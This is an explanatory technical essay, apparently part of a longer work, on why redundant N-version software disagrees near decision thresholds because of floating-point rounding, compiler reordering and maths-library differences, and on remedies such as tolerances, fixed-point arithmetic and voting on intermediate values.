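Suppose a controller opens a valve to 20% if a calculated pressure ratio is below 1 and to 80% otherwise. One version calculates 0.9999999 and another 1.0000001, because they perform the same operations in a different order. Either setting would be safe at a ratio so close to 1, but the voter receives 20 and 80 and reports that a version has failed.

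With three versions and one comparison, two of the versions must still agree. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, explains that a second comparison can separate those two as well. In the next table, versions that find a ratio below 1 then compare another value with 0.5.

| Version | Ratio (threshold 1) | Other value (threshold 0.5) | Valve |
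|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9999999 | 0.4999999 | 20% |
| B | 0.9999998 | 0.5000001 | 35% |
| C | 1.0000001 | Not needed | 80% |

No version is faulty, but there is no majority. Any one of them would have controlled the valve well on its own, so the redundancy caused the failure.

How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the program stores. A controller that calculates everything from its current inputs disagrees only briefly, because it soon moves away from the threshold. An autopilot that stores a flight mode based on height may disagree with its counterparts until the next clear measurement puts them all in the same mode. The worst case is a decision that a program never revisits. If one version marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, while the others keep using it, the versions may never agree again.

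#### How often this happens

The smaller the difference between two versions' results, the less often they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Suppose a value is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the threshold is 1, and the two results always differ by 0.0000002, which is typical of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The threshold falls between them once in ten million comparisons, or about once every 83 minutes at 2,000 comparisons a second. With 64-bit numbers that differ by 0.0000000000000002, this would happen about once in 160,000 years.

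Real values are not spread evenly, however. A controller tries to hold a quantity near its target, which may be close to a threshold. Even at 64 bits, the order of addition can change the result for round decimal numbers. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If two versions add in these different orders, a test for "more than 0.6" succeeds in one and fails in the other whenever these inputs occur.

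#### Faults in the launch interceptor experiment

The problem also affects experiments, because the reference program used as the oracle has its own rounding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, valid programs differed from the reference because they measured an angle differently. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) had raised the same objection to Knight and Leveson's original experiment. If the reference program uses one reasonable formula and several students use another, their answers will differ from the reference on the same borderline inputs, and the experimenter will wrongly count these differences as correlated faults.

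ORA, a company that worked on proving programs correct, gave the students' cosine comparison as an example. Since a program has to calculate the cosine of an angle first anyway, ORA did not see why converting it back to an angle should be better. It is better in this experiment because the programs compared numbers to six digits. At that precision, 3.14139 and 3.14109 are different angles, but their cosines both round to −1.00000. ORA's objection is stronger for a program that compares at full precision.

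ORA also found a condition that can change abruptly with a tiny change in the input. The condition depends on a point's distance from the line through two other points, or from those two points if they coincide. For example, the point might be (1010, 0) and the other two (1000.00001, 0) and (1000.00002, 0). In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the line through the two points passes through the first, so the distance is 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1000.00001 and 1000.00002 round to the same value, so the two points coincide and the distance is 10. Both programs apply the rule correctly to the numbers they hold. Rust and Java programmers choose between the 32-bit and 64-bit types, while Python's ordinary floating-point numbers are 64-bit.

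Not all disagreements between versions come from rounding. When ORA's staff read an Ada program by students at Syracuse University, they found that it always used the circle through three points, even where a smaller circle would enclose them. Coding agents made the same mistake 32 years later. ORA concluded that someone has to read the code to tell a real fault from a borderline disagreement.

ORA proposed reducing false alarms by running the reference program several times with small random changes to the numbers it compares, and accepting any answer that appears in at least one run. This is easy to do, but it would also miss some faults that show only near a threshold. It doesn't help a voter, which still has to choose between two acceptable answers.

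### Where the small differences come from

Most decimal arithmetic on a computer involves rounding, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 is still 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Compilers can change the order to make a program faster if the programmer selects an option that allows it. They can also combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. Neither change counts as miscompilation, because the compiler is allowed to make it.

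Jiang, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *BMOA*, compiled six small C programs with Clang under nine settings and ran them on inputs chosen to be sensitive to rounding. Results differed from those under the strictest setting in 20 of 63 combinations of program, input and setting, including two where the program tested values near a threshold. In 16 of the 20, the differing result was closer to the exact one. One sum came to 61 under strict rules and 992 after reordering, while the correct answer was 1,952. A voter comparing these two builds would detect the disagreement but not that both results were badly wrong.

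Different compilers add further differences. Wang and Rubio-González (2025), in *LLM-Based Program Generation for Triggering Numerical Inconsistencies Across Compilers*, had GPT-4.1 mini write 1,000 C programs intended to make compilers disagree. They compiled them with GCC, Clang and nvcc, Nvidia's compiler for graphics processors, and counted every result that differed in even one bit. The published rates are shares of all 18,000 comparisons. Converted to shares of the 1,000 programs, they look like this:

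| Setting | GCC and Clang | GCC and nvcc | Clang and nvcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation, no combined operations | 9% | 24% | 33% |
| High optimisation (-O3) | 29% | 33% | 4% |
| The same with "fast maths" | 38% | 48% | 22% |

("Fast maths" lets a compiler break the usual rules of arithmetic for speed.)

These programs were designed to provoke disagreements, so ordinary software should disagree less. With programs from an older random generator, GCC and Clang differed on only about 0.5% at every setting except fast maths, where they differed on 18%. GCC and nvcc differed on about 12% even without optimisation. One likely reason is that the GCC and Clang programs used the same GNU maths library for functions such as sine, while the nvcc programs used Nvidia's. The nvcc programs also ran on different hardware from the others.

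So the shared maths library that could give two versions the same wrong answer may also keep their correct answers identical. Versions can avoid depending on a shared library by using correctly rounded ones, which always return the representable number closest to the exact result (or the appropriate neighbour, if the program has selected another way of rounding). *Ziv* (2026), which presents a programming language for writing these libraries, points out that their output is the same on every platform. Two teams could therefore write separate code for the sine function, with separate faults, and still get results that match to the last bit wherever both are right.

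The common libraries don't yet work this way. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) tested the GNU library's 64-bit functions as a source of results for formats of 10 to 32 bits. In every format, they rounded some results incorrectly. For sine in a 31-bit format, more than 200 million results were wrong, roughly one in ten. The errors come from rounding twice, as when 2.49 is rounded to 2.5 and then to 3 instead of 2.

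Correctly rounded replacements exist, but they are large. According to *Ziv*, CORE-MATH has 161,000 lines of code for 193 functions, and LLVM-libc has 61,000 lines for 117. According to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025), some of CORE-MATH's 64-bit functions stop with an error message when an input is too hard to round. The next international standard for decimal arithmetic will probably require correct rounding for core functions. This requirement would remove the differences between maths libraries but not those caused by the order of additions.

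### Tolerances, whole numbers and agreed values

A voter can allow for differing arithmetic by treating outputs as equal if they are close enough. This works for a calculation without branches, where correct outputs differ only slightly. With branches, correct versions can produce outputs as far apart as valve settings of 20% and 80%, and a tolerance wide enough to accept both as equal would also accept almost any fault.

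Comparing outputs within a tolerance can give contradictory results even when the outputs are close. With a tolerance of 0.5, an output of 1.0 agrees with 1.4, and 1.4 agrees with 1.8, but 1.0 doesn't agree with 1.8. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) warned that this problem grows with the number of versions. Taking the middle value, as the Boeing 777's computers do, avoids having to decide which outputs are equal. But if two correct versions return 20 and 80 and a faulty one returns 50, the middle value is the faulty 50.

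Moving the tolerance or the rounding into the programs doesn't work either. If every version rounds to six decimal places before comparing, 0.9999999 and 1.0000001 both become 1.000000 and the versions agree. But 0.99999949 becomes 0.999999 and 0.99999951 becomes 1.000000, so versions still disagree when their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

Brilliant and colleagues proved that no such rule can succeed unless the versions communicate. The textbook chapter gives their theorem for whole numbers. A successful rule would have to turn any two neighbouring numbers into the same result, so 1 would give the same result as 2, 2 the same as 3, and so on. Every number would then give the same result, making the comparison useless.

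Brilliant and colleagues suggested having each version signal the voter when a comparison was too close to trust, so that the voter would temporarily ignore that version's output. This requires changes to every version and to the voter, and it reduces redundancy just when the versions disagree. In the valve example, all three versions would send the signal, and the voter would have no outputs to count. For decisions that a program never revisits, the only practical answer, according to the chapter, is to switch to a backup or a safe state.

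Fixed-point arithmetic removes many of the differences by storing quantities as whole numbers of a small unit, such as cents or thousandths of a degree. Sums are then exact and come out the same in any order, provided they stay within range. Division still needs rounding, so the order of operations can change the result. If three sensors each read 1 unit, adding them and dividing by 3 gives an average of 1, but dividing each reading by 3 first and dropping the remainders gives 0. Languages also round negative quotients differently, as C and Python do with −7 divided by 2. The specification would have to prescribe the order of operations and the rounding of each step, which would determine most of the algorithm.

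Voting on intermediate values solves the valve problem because the versions communicate. Before the first comparison, they exchange their ratios and all continue with the middle one, 0.9999999. All three then find it below 1, and a vote on the second value settles the other comparison. However, every version must calculate the same quantities and wait for the others at the same points. A program that compares a squared distance with 25 has no distance to contribute when the others vote on whether it exceeds 5. The UCLA landing programs, with their prescribed intermediate results, had the same restriction.
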